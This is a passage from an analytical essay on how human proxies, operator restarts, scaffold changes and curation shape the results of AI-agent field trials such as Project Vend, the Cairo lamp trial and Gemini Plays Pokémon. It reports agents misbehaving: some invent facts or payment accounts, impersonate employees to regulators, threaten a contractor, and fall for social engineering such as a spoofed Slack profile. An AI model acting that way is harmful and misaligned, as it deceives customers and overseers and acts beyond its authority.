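Sol's score was nearly nine-tenths lower without the hint page than with it. A log entry that described the page as "gave general project advice before the start" would be accurate but almost useless, because it would also fit a page that left out the stands. The log should contain the page's full text and, if the operator revised it between runs, the version each run received.

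The entry for a mid-run hint should also include what the agent was doing when the hint arrived and what it had already tried. For example, Papailiopoulos's key message included the question "Can't we break down each 32 to 32/8?", which means little to someone who doesn't know that Claude Code was using 65,000 symbols at the time.

If the operator also saves the agent's state just before sending a hint, someone can later restart from that point several times, with and without the hint, and measure how much it helped. This is practical for a coding task on one computer, but it wouldn't work for a shop, because nobody can return the customers to an earlier state.

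## People who act for the agent: Project Vend and the Cairo lamp trial

An agent can receive advice as text, but it needs people to carry the crates, sign the lease and pay the supplier. It is easy to leave these human proxies out of a record because everyone expects a program to need them. But they can also notice that an order makes no sense, or carry on working when the agent has stopped.

### Executing, judging and rescuing

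A proxy executes an instruction when the agent has already decided everything that matters, for example by putting ten cans of cola in the slot the agent named. A proxy supplies judgement when she solves a problem the instruction left open, for example by putting the cans in the fridge door because the slot is full. In a rescue, a person prevents the agent from making a loss, breaking the law or getting stuck.

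One way to tell execution from judgement is to ask whether the result would have been the same if the person had done exactly what the agent asked and nothing more. If so, the person only executed. Nobody can be certain of the answer in a trial that happens once, but readers can attempt one if the log keeps the agent's instruction next to what the person did. The label applies to the act rather than the person, since a shop assistant can both execute instructions and use judgement in one afternoon.

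### Stocking the shelves and playing the wholesaler

According to Claudius's prompt in the first phase of Project Vend, the "kind humans" at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free. Claudius requested this work through an email tool that, Anthropic explains, couldn't send real mail. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius.

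Restocking is mostly execution. Inspection involves more judgement, since the person who looks into the fridge decides what is worth mentioning. In playing the wholesaler, the staff stood in for a part of the world that the agent had to deal with. Anthropic credits Claudius with quickly finding two sellers of Dutch products when a customer asked for a brand of chocolate milk. Claudius found them with a real web search, but it never had to get a reply from them. The wholesaler was played by the operator's own partner, which had every reason to reply. In the Cairo trial described below, by contrast, an agent made about 60 calls and emails to real businesses and filled in four web forms without getting one usable quote. Faulty tools explain part of that result, and Cairo's electronics shops are not directly comparable to American wholesalers.

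On 31 March 2025 Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, its restocking company. When a real employee said that no Sarah worked there, the agent threatened to find another restocking service.

The second phase added machines in New York and London. In its report on that phase, Anthropic thanks two more people for keeping shelves stocked in their offices, and another two for "some sales advice". It doesn't say what the advice was, or whether the agents or the people designing the trial received it. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began engraving logos on the tungsten cubes itself, which made it much easier to sell some of them at a profit. If one of the agents asked for the etching machine, it deserves part of the credit, but Anthropic doesn't say whose idea it was.

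### Who places the order

A human checked every purchase in the second phase, and such checks can prevent large losses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. At one machine, people created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a human still had to complete the purchase. In another case, a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. The email failed human review and was not sent.

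The machines' accounts would not include the MacBooks. A shop's profit therefore depends partly on the people who approve its purchases. To know how much, a reader would need the number of purchases they refused and what those would have cost. Anthropic published neither figure for Project Vend, though a tally of the human decisions should have been no harder to produce than the similar figures it published for Seymour Cash, the AI agent that managed Claudius. Seymour refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and granted about eight times as many.

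An agent can look worse than it is when the people acting for it are slow, so the log should show how long the agent waited. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once, when they were unresponsive for some time, an agent serving as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many pointless tasks.

### Getting the agents out of trouble

Anthropic concluded after the second phase that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Some of it was physical, such as delivering items and stacking shelves. The rest was getting the agents out of awkward situations with customers, like the illegal onion contract.

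In another case, an employee reported that people were taking goods from the fridge without paying. Claudius wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. Then it asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off and said the chief executive would have to approve it anyway.

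The staff vote to name the new manager agent, the chief executive, also went wrong. A colleague named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take control back from this "imposter CEO" and give it to Seymour.

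In the onion and security job cases, bystanders supplied a fact and the agents dropped their plans. In Mihir's case, the overseers took back control. Anthropic doesn't say whether they used a message, a new prompt or a change to the agent's records, so it isn't clear whether Claudius was persuaded or overruled.

Anthropic's staff also created many of these problems. A product engineer proposed the onion futures contract, and a different employee explained why it was illegal. Ordinary customers would seldom propose such a contract, so a count of rescues alone would make the agents look more helpless than they might be elsewhere. Each log entry for a rescue should include who caused the problem and who resolved it.

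People rescued the machines in the safety report in similar ways. One agent announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. By its own estimate, the agent had taken on about $493,345 in costs against $40 in revenue. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. It deserves some credit for asking. Andon Labs adds that reminders about profit, from its employees or from well-meaning customers, helped keep agents on track.

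### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run and made stronger claims about their autonomy. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports co-founder Lukas Petersson's account of agents that run real businesses with no human decision-makers. In its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, the company promises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

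The store, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in spring 2026. It is managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

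People also make some decisions. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Luna at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend peak and that the schedule changed after a discussion with the team. The attendants are legally employed by Andon Labs, whose team handles personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift.

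In August 2026 the store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, attributes the dismissal to Luna, but notes that it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* gives the steps:

- Andon Labs asked Luna to review the attendance records against the store's policies.
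- Luna suggested a formal warning.
- The company gave it further guidance, and Luna recommended dismissal.
- Staff checked the legal and ethical implications and carried out the decision.

People raised the matter, changed the outcome and did the firing. How much of the judgement was Luna's depends on how their guidance was worded. If they wrote "Look up your own policy", they left the decision to Luna, but if they wrote "a warning seems too mild", they largely made it themselves.

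Months earlier, a commenter on the forum Hacker News had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the store's second week. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to "the Board". It gave examples, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human had approved, but no log. The examples may well be accurate, but Luna's account is a poor substitute for a written record because Luna can forget its own staff policy.

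The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and manages human baristas. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

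Mona's employees have also served as financial and legal proxies, not always willingly. In AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*, one barista said that Mona regularly asked him to cover purchases with his own money and messaged him at all hours of the night. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. When an agent uses a person's name this way, the person has done nothing and so has not intervened, but the agent has still used a human identity to get something done.

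Andon Labs acts as a backup. One of its staff told AFP that Mona had set a good salary and that the company would have stepped in otherwise. Willison thinks it should step in far more often. He wants human operators to check outgoing actions that affect outsiders, after Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen and wrote to suppliers under the heading "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. Such checks would protect people who never agreed to take part. They would also add a lot of human judgement to the café's results, and the company would need to record that judgement.

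### What the support cost

Neither of Anthropic's reports on Project Vend gives the number of interventions, the hours people worked or the cost. The published prompt has a variable name in place of the hourly fee, and Anthropic doesn't say what the fee was, how many hours Andon Labs billed or whether the money came out of the shop's balance. The safety report says that no agent made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team", but doesn't say how often the team intervened.

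This gap could easily make a shop that was losing money look slightly profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven machines needed one hour of restocking a week at $20 an hour. Labour would then cost $140 a week, or $2,800 over 20 weeks. That is about a fifth of the machines' total sales, which were a little over $14,000, and it doesn't include the cost of stock.

The press has reported rent, budgets and sales for the later businesses. bzh.life puts the store's early loss at about $13,000, without a breakdown. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. No count of Andon Labs' interventions or total of its staff's hours is known for either business. These figures would be awkward for a company that advertises the absence of humans, but small ones would be the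 best evidence for its claim.

### Two workers in Cairo

The Memphis simulation grew out of a real trial that ran from 1 to 7 October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, under the name Seb, directed two paid workers in Cairo through Telegram. The agent had five shifts and the same goal and budget (7,000 Egyptian pounds) as in the simulation. The trial ended with two finished lamps.

Ahmed and Khalil decided beforehand what the workers could do. The workers could not cut materials or do anything that required training, so a technician had to do all the wiring. They could pay only for purchases covered by one of Seb's numbered spending requests. They had to refuse any request that was unethical, illegal or a risk to their health or safety, and either of them could halt the project with a command that Seb couldn't see. They knew from the start that an AI would direct them. Anthropic published no comparable rules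 for the people who worked for Claudius. The Cairo rules protected the workers, and the spending rule also makes it easier to see who decided what, because each authorised purchase has a matching request.

The table applies the question about literal obedience to four things the workers did.

| What the workers did | If they had followed Seb's instructions to the letter | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
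| Bought an LED module, a socket and a cable from exact part codes | They would have bought the same parts | Execution |
| Worked out a card stand with Seb over four rounds of photos | Perhaps no second lamp, depending on whose ideas went into the stand | Execution or judgement |
| Left spending requests open after paying or cancelling | Seb would have seen more money to spend | Faulty execution |
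| Proposed leaving for the client's address | They would have waited for a message that wasn't coming | Attempted rescue |

The open requests left Seb with little available money and extra bookkeeping. Each request reserved its amount until a worker reported the payment or cancellation. On the last afternoon, 17 of the 33 requests were still open and Seb saw only about 100 pounds available, although the workers reported paying only 3,045 pounds in the whole trial. Between 13:00 and 16:00, 21 of the 78 messages Seb sent were about bookkeeping.

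Ahmed and Khalil also counted the workers' mistakes, such as misreading an instruction or changing route without saying so. Over 19 shift-hours each, one worker made about nine mistakes (0.45 per hour) and the other about fourteen (0.76 per hour). But Ahmed and Khalil blame the low score more on Seb's own decisions. Seb bought only one of a shop's five phone stands, at 180 pounds, and turned down card that could have been made into more stands. After the first lamp worked, it waited a day before sending parts for more lamps to a technician 75 minutes away.

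The workers had to deliver the lamps by 17:00 on the Wednesday, and they finished the second one at 15:45. At 16:07 Seb stopped responding because the company providing the model ran out of capacity. The outage wasn't Seb's fault, but Seb had never told the workers when to leave. At 16:25 one of them proposed going without instructions. The paper's account of the afternoon stops there, so it isn't clear whether both lamps reached the client in time, but if they did, it was because the workers acted on their own.

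The Cairo lamp trial has a much better record than Project Vend. Ahmed and Khalil released Seb's transcript, the workers' messages, the spending requests and the photos, with some parts removed, along with a list of every setback that shops, rides or workers caused. But the paper doesn't list the workers' useful ideas. They must have contributed a good deal, because every fact Seb could act on came from their calls and visits, and none came from its own calls and emails. Someone could compile the missing list from the released messages. The workers' wages came from a separate budget, and the paper doesn't give the amount. Together they worked 38 hours, or 19 per lamp.

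### Does it matter that the agent has no body?

Physical help is often treated as neutral. Petersson's claim allows for this, since by "zero human decision-makers" he doesn't mean that there are no people at work. The argument behind it needs four premises:

1. The trial tests decisions, so a lack of hands is no failing.
2. The agent's instructions settle everything that affects the result.
3. Any competent person would carry them out equally well.
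4. The agent's accounts include what the help cost.

If all four hold, the agent gets credit for the result, no matter who did the physical work. The first is reasonable for a shop or a lamp workshop, and GPT-6.1 Sol shouldn't lose marks because it can't hold a phone stand.

The second premise fails when a proxy has to use judgment. Mona's plan for the eggs was complete and clear, but the baristas got a better result by refusing to follow it. In Cairo, the worker had no instruction to follow and had to decide what to do.

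The evidence against the third premise is weaker. One Cairo worker made mistakes about 1.7 times as often as the other, but they made so few that the difference may be due to chance. Still, it shows that an agent's score could depend on whom it works with. The fourth premise fails in Cairo, where the 7,000 pounds did not cover wages, and it fails whenever a barista pays for the shopping. Outsiders cannot check whether it holds for Project Vend.

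To judge whether an agent can manage a café, it seems fair to compare it with a human manager who has the same employees. Human managers also depend on their employees' common sense, and nobody thinks less of a café owner because a barista refused to put eggs in the wrong oven. Luna and Mona chose their own staff, so they seem to deserve credit for choosing people who speak up. But this comparison treats the employees' judgement as part of the result, which contradicts the argument for neutrality. It also doesn't cover help from the operator, because most café managers have no laboratory reading their messages and ready to correct the wages they set.

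It is safer to let proxies use their judgment, and have them note each time they depart from an instruction or act without one, than to hold them to a strict rule. An operator could try to make physical help neutral by requiring proxies to follow the agent's instructions exactly and to ask the agent when one is unclear or looks wrong. The spending rule in Cairo came close to this for money. As a general rule, it would be slow and sometimes dangerous. A barista should not follow an instruction that would blow up an oven, even if refusing affects the experiment.

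## Restarts and changes to the system during a trial

The baristas in Stockholm worked around Mona's mistakes without changing its software. Operators can also restart an agent, rewrite its prompt or replace its model. After enough of these changes, a trial may end with a largely different agent under the same name.

### Four acts called a restart

Suppose an operator claims that an agent ran for 300 hours with a few restarts. "Restart" can mean at least four things, and the claim is stronger under some of these meanings than others.

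The operator may have resumed the run from its saved state, in which case the agent carries on from where it stopped, with its current task and recent messages in place. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a computer game, saving the game's state after each round of training and loading it before the next. The claim of 300 hours remains almost accurate after such a restart, as long as the operator leaves out the downtime and logs any repair. Outside a game, though, an operator can save only the agent's side of the situation. If the agent manages a shop, for example, customers keep writing to the shop while the agent is switched off.

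A restart with memory kept gives the agent a new session with its old notes, but it loses anything it hadn't written down. The AI Village's scaffold does this automatically many times a day, without human intervention. When a person does it by hand, it can be a real help. An Anthropic engineering post on long coding runs compares two ways to handle an agent's context (the text a model can take in at once) filling up. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and continues the same session. A context reset ends the session and gives a new one a handover document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this, so the engineer used resets.

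An agent that keeps its notes through a restart also keeps the mistakes in them. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded one interface error after another in its memory, so it expected the next misclick to be a bug as well. The AI Village team doesn't know whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same, because the Village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. After a restart that keeps the notes, the operator can claim 300 hours of work from one set of notes, but not in one session.

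A full restart erases the agent's memory and resets the task, so the count of hours should also restart from zero. But the operator still knows where the last attempt failed, and in a shop trial the customers still know how they got their discounts.

Discarding a run means leaving it out of the reported result. Operators often discard a run when they start afresh, but they can report both runs instead. The remaining run may have lasted 300 hours without help, but readers cannot tell how often the agent manages that.

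### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose that faults stop an agent at random, once every 50 hours on average. A 100-hour run will have two faults on average, and the probability that it has none is e⁻², or about 14 per cent, so most runs will fail unless someone repairs the agent.

If two agents each have faults at random, on average once every 50 hours, their 100-hour trials can look very different depending on how the operators restart them. An operator who resumes from the saved state after each fault will always reach 100 hours, usually with a couple of repairs in the log. Another operator, who starts afresh after each fault and reports only the run that finishes, will need 7.4 attempts on average and about 320 hours of running (50 × (e² − 1)). The second operator can truthfully report a 100-hour run with no repairs, which looks better than the first operator's result even though the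 agents are equally reliable.

Real faults are rarely this random. A disk that slowly fills up makes a crash more likely as the run goes on, and a bug in one web form stops the agent every time it reaches that form.

Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt. An operator who runs five attempts and discards the failures has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, of having at least one success to publish.

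This assumes that nothing changes between attempts. If the operator improves the scaffold after each failure, so that the chance of success goes from 20 per cent to 30, 40, 50 and 60, the probability of at least one success rises to about 93 per cent. Any success is then more likely to come from a later, better version, but one success in a few attempts is poor evidence of how good that version is.

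### Gemini Plays Pokémon

In a project that live-streamed an AI agent playing a game, the developers discarded one run and changed the system many times. The project isn't quite a field trial, because a game has no real customers or money, but it ran in public for weeks.

On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the Game Boy role-playing game Pokémon Blue. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent completed the game in 813 hours in its first run and 406.5 hours in its second. Google calls the first run the development run and says the second was "fully autonomous", with a fixed scaffold.

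This partial history is based on Zhang's own account on the project's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Some further details come from *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an essay published during the first run.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | The first run starts, with the March version of the model | To see how well the model could play |
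| 14 April | Zhang adds a second copy of Gemini to plan routes | The agent was lost in a maze |
| Day missing | He edits the prompt to discourage planning routes between floors | The agent was hallucinating |
| Day missing | He adds another copy of Gemini for boulder puzzles | Slow progress on the last two of four puzzles |
| 2 May | The first run ends | The agent completes the game |
| 17 May | A second run starts, with the May version of the model | To test the improved system |
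| 22 May | He discards that run and starts afresh, with unspecified "minor harness improvements" | Viewers wanted to watch it beside a new run by Claude |

The route planner could help almost anywhere in the game, while the boulder tool was much narrower. The boulder tool's prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, and left the solving to the model. Still, a person had noticed what the agent was bad at and built a specialized tool for it. Gemini wrote most of both tools' prompts, but on Zhang's initiative. Binksmith mentions Pokémon scaffolds when he explains why the Village's scaffold is so general. With tools built for one game, he says, it is hard to know how much of the problem a clever programmer has solved.

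Zhang writes that he gave only one specific hint. Because of a bug in the game, a character had to be spoken to twice before he would hand over a key, and Zhang told Gemini so. The essay also says that when Gemini was lost in the maze, Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze there, but Gemini refused and left the floor. Zhang may have thought of this instruction as steering, but it was also a hint because it ruled out every other floor. The log should include it even though Gemini didn't follow it.

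The run that Zhang discarded in May had lasted five days. His reason had nothing to do with how it was going, so this does little harm to the result, although Google's account begins only on 22 May. His rule for the new run, which matters more, was to intervene only if Gemini was stuck because of a limitation of the system, which might take weeks to establish. He would then improve the system and reset the run. This rule is sensible for testing a finished system, but it guarantees that any run that reaches the end will be free of such interventions. To interpret "fully autonomous", a reader therefore needs to know how many runs the operator reset on the way, and the known number here is one.

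### What halved the time

Several changes could explain why the second run was 406.5 hours shorter than the first. It had the finished scaffold, including the route planner and the boulder tool, from the start, whereas the first run got those tools partway through. It also used a newer version of the model and a new prompt, which told Gemini to play like someone completely new to the game. Earlier, the agent had spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later remakes of the game. Google thinks the new prompt prevented some mistakes of this kind, though it may also have kept the agent from using things it correctly remembered.

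The second run also went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the first run avoided, so the halving may understate the improvement. Luck plays a large part too. The agent needed 17 attempts to get two essential items from an area called the Safari Zone in the first run, and only 5 in the second. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions that the agent failed there once because its bag was full. It estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten complete games, which would take perhaps a year.

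Later work by Karten and colleagues, with Zhang as joint first author, comes closer to isolating one change. It compares two models that started Pokémon Crystal with the same scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference was largest at a lighthouse, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck repeating bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the next badge. Getting stuck in one place can therefore dominate a comparison of this kind. The scaffolds also diverged during play, because the models wrote and rewrote many of their own tools.

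An agent's edits to its own tools are not human help, so it matters who made each edit. For a run of Pokémon Yellow Legacy in 2025, Karten and colleagues chart how often the agent's skills and specialist helpers changed in every 2,000 turns, and show 14 versions of one battle-planning prompt with their turn numbers. This is an excellent record of the agent's edits. But the chart leaves out the main system prompt, which people rewrote by hand as they watched the stream, so it can't show how much the humans did.

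The agent also got many retries within that run. It lost to the game's final champion three times and won on the fourth attempt. Those attempts are part of the task because every player gets them, whereas starting a new game with an empty memory counts as a new run.

### Project Vend's second phase

In its first report on Project Vend, Anthropic blamed many of the shop's losses on missing tools and weak prompts, and proposed several remedies, including a customer database, better search tools and stronger prompting. Much of the second phase consisted of putting these into practice. Anthropic describes these changes:

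- Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius got a database of customers, suppliers and orders.
- Its inventory now showed what it had paid for each item.
- It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, and could collect payment before it ordered anything.
- Its prompt required it to check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote.
- Two more agents joined: Seymour Cash as chief executive, and Clothius to design and sell merchandise.
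- Stronger prompts discouraged unwise discounts. They also put a stop to Seymour's habit of chatting with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence".

The results improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly profits showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady gains from October. Anthropic is a little more cautious. It writes that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated", and jokes that a business that can't yet reliably make money on its most popular items may not be ready to expand abroad.

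After Seymour became the shop's chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Seymour also granted far more requests for leniency than it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour.

That suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic gives no dollar amounts, so the figures can't confirm it. Suppose a shop used to grant 100 discounts a month of $2 each and ten refunds of $10 each. Cutting the discounts by 80 per cent would save $160 a month, and tripling the refunds would cost an extra $200, so the new manager's changes would lose the shop $40 a month. If the discounts had been slightly larger, the same percentage changes would have saved the shop money.

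### Why nobody can divide up the profit

The list has six main changes: the models, the database, the cost information, the procedures, the chief executive and the prompts. Each could be present or absent, which makes 64 possible versions of the shop. Anthropic ran a few of these, one after another, with no clear break between the phases. The starting point is also unclear, because Andon Labs had already given Claudius better tools by the time the first report came out in June 2025.

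The customers changed as well. Anthropic notes that its staff were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts under any manager. The profit chart also combines all the locations, including New York and London. Clothius added new products, such as stress balls, and many of them made a decent profit. Profits could therefore have risen even if Claudius had not become a better manager.

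The changes also depended on one another. A rule that Claudius must check a supplier's price helps little without a tool for finding the price, and cost information doesn't help if the agent quotes a figure without looking at it. So it may not make sense to ask how many dollars came from the procedures alone.

Karten and colleagues found that the same change to a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. They built a self-improving scaffold, which automatically rewrites an agent's prompt, notes and tools during play, and tested it on Pokémon Emerald. With this scaffold, the median Gemini 3 Pro run reached every milestone they tracked for $130 in model fees, compared with 98 per cent of them for $215 with a bare scaffold. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20 per cent of the milestones with the bare scaffold, but only 3 to 13 per cent with the self-improving one. If Sonnet 3.7 had received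 all of Claudius's new tools, it might have used them well or been confused by them.

Anthropic ranks the required procedures among its most effective changes. There is decent evidence that they had some effect, because Claudius stopped hastily quoting low prices and began quoting higher, more realistic ones. But The Decoder's subheading, which credits structure over "raw intelligence", goes too far, because nobody ran the new models without the procedures or the old model with them.

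The Anthropic engineering post describes the same difficulty with a coding agent. The engineer first cut the scaffold down radically, found that performance got worse, and couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. This works when a run lasts a few hours and is easy to repeat, but a shop trial held in autumn 2025 can't be rerun under the same conditions.

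Anthropic had one good opportunity to compare the setups from both phases when it lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters tried both. This would have been a much fairer test than using Anthropic's own staff in spring and autumn, even if the reporters learned some tricks from the first setup before trying the second. Anthropic's report gives no sales figures from the newsroom.

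### Repairs and removals in the AI Village

The Village has had a longer series of smaller changes. Binksmith mentions pauses to repair the scaffold, but not how many there were or how long they lasted. The Gemini agents also have two standing instructions that the others lack. They must look up a button's exact position before clicking it and never take more than one action in a single reply. The team added these instructions because the Gemini agents kept making the same mistakes.

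Binksmith calls such additions rare and minimal. This one is only two lines long, but it targets the misclicking that had ruined Gemini 2.5 Pro's merchandise contest. If the Gemini agents click more accurately now, the reason may be newer models, the instructions or both. Binksmith publishes the exact words, which is more than most operators do, but not the date they were added. With the date, someone who has the Village's data could count misclicks before and after the change.

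The team has also removed agents. Grok 4 was removed because it couldn't use the tools, and OpenAI's o3 was removed after spreading false information for months. In the worst case, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed it existed. They all spent more than eight hours searching for it. Retired agents can return with their memories intact, which would be a restart with memory kept, however long the gap.

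Removing a weak agent can raise a group's average score even if the others don't improve. If four agents score 2, 6, 6 and 6, their average rises from 5 to 6 when the weakest one leaves. The others may also do better, since the Village's agents influence each other and would no longer be sent to look for contacts that don't exist. The team's review reports that agents in late 2025 did substantially better than those earlier in the year. Most of its examples compare particular models, such as o3 and GPT-5.2, so they don't depend on group averages. But the later models worked with different agents, for longer hours and under different guidance.

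The team twice came close to testing a single change. In one case, it added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, in a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and ran it beside the original. Over four months the team noticed no major difference in competence. The design was sound because both copies used the same model and worked over the same period. But noticing is a weak way to measure competence, and the team could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 20 per cent.

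The other occasion was a repeat of a contest to play as many computer games as possible. In the original, agents announced which games they were beating and others copied them. When the Village team repeated the contest, changing only this sharing by removing it, agents stayed with whatever game they had tried first. This is fairly convincing evidence that the sharing had changed their choices.

### The case for repairing as you go

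One response is to forbid changes once a trial has started. Andon Labs takes roughly this approach with Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the company's founders explain that a test should ideally stay the same because every update means paying to run all the models again. They saved their improvements for a second version, and they keep the scaffold simple and identical for every model. However, the company kept adjusting the real shop throughout Project Vend.

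A simulated customer loses nothing when the agent makes a mistake, but for a time Claudius told real customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. An operator who left such a fault alone to keep the experiment clean would be treating customers badly.

Repairs also let operators see what happens late in a trial. In the first calculation above, only 14 per cent of unrepaired runs reach their hundredth hour, so a team that never repaired anything would learn a lot about the first day but very little about the fourth. Karten and colleagues similarly argue that methods that go back to the start after every change can't reach problems that appear only deep in a game. The argument is stronger for real work, where an operator may be unable to go back to the start.

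Many of these trials are also meant to develop the system being tested. Zhang's stated aim in the first run was to show the development of a system that could finish the game, and adding a boulder tool halfway through was the right choice for that aim.

When an operator changes the system during a trial, the final result can't be attributed to any single version of it. If the operator also makes each change to fix whatever the agent last got stuck on, the scaffold gradually comes to fit the obstacles of that particular trial. For example, a tool for solving boulder puzzles will help a lot in a cave full of boulders, but it may not help elsewhere. To find out whether the changes have made the agent better in general, the operator has to stop making them and test the agent on something new.

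Zhang developed the system in one run, then froze it and tested it in another, although he used the same game both times. This is a good model for anyone who has the time. For a shop or a café, it would be more practical to fix immediately anything that harms people or stops the agent altogether, and to make all other improvements on fixed dates, perhaps once a month. Each version would then run undisturbed for a few weeks.

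### What a version record needs

Software developers already keep histories of every change to their code, so most of this work costs an operator very little. For a trial, the record should add the following to the intervention log:

- a number for each version of the system, covering the model, prompts, tools and any memory that a person has edited
- every change by the agent itself or an outside supplier, in the same detail as the operator's own, even if someone later reversed it
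- for each stop, how long it lasted and which of the four kinds of restart followed
- every run that the operator discarded, with its length, its result so far and the reason

Changes made by outside suppliers are easy to overlook. A company that provides a model over the internet may update it during a trial, and the agent may then behave differently even though the operator has not intervened.

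Results should be split by version as well. Suppose a shop loses $40 a week for six weeks under version 1, makes $10 a week for two weeks under version 2, and makes $60 a week for twelve weeks under version 3. Its average over the 20 weeks is a profit of $25 a week, which matches none of the three versions. The split at least shows that version 3 did well for twelve weeks, though two weeks are too few to say much about version 2.

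A dated record still can't prove that a change caused an improvement, since the customers may have got bored in the same week. To test whether it did, the operator needs to run the old version at the same time as the new one. Project Vend had two machines in San Francisco during its second phase. If a copy of the old Claudius had run one of them for a month while the new one ran the other, Anthropic could have compared their profits directly, though the old version might have sold a few more tungsten cubes at a loss.

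## Selecting and approving what an agent publishes: Truth Terminal

Curation is choosing which of an agent's outputs the public sees. An operator can use it to change how good an agent looks without changing the agent's model, prompt or tools. Curation often happens at an approval gate, but either can exist without the other. The purchase checks in Project Vend were an approval gate, but their purpose wasn't to choose what the public saw. An operator who lets an agent post freely and later deletes the dull posts is curating without a gate.

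Truth Terminal, Andy Ayrey's account on X, is the best-known case. Journalists called it an autonomous millionaire, but Ayrey said he selected its text.

### What a person can do with a draft

- A veto is a yes or no to a single draft. The model has chosen the words, and the person decides only whether anyone will read them.
- Choosing among drafts gives the person more influence. If someone picks one of four continuations at each of five points in a text, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible results, and the model wrote every word of all of them.
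- Asking for another draft can mean a bare "again", which amounts to choosing among drafts one at a time. If the request includes a reason, such as "shorter, and less rude", it is also a steering message.
- Editing changes the words themselves, and deleting some of them counts.

A café's agent might draft the post "Our sandwiches are the best in Stockholm and the place next door has rats." A veto would leave the café with no post. Any of the other three acts could produce "Our sandwiches are the best in Stockholm", and a customer reading that could not tell whether the agent had dropped the claim about rats without help.

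### How Truth Terminal's posts were made

Before Truth Terminal, Ayrey set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly and put the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one conversation, the models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then tried to train a model on his own conversations with Claude. He told Pirate Wires, an American online magazine, that he got the code wrong and gave far too much weight to exchanges where Claude refused a request. He had wanted a curious and reflective copy of himself, but the result was much more like a teenage troll.

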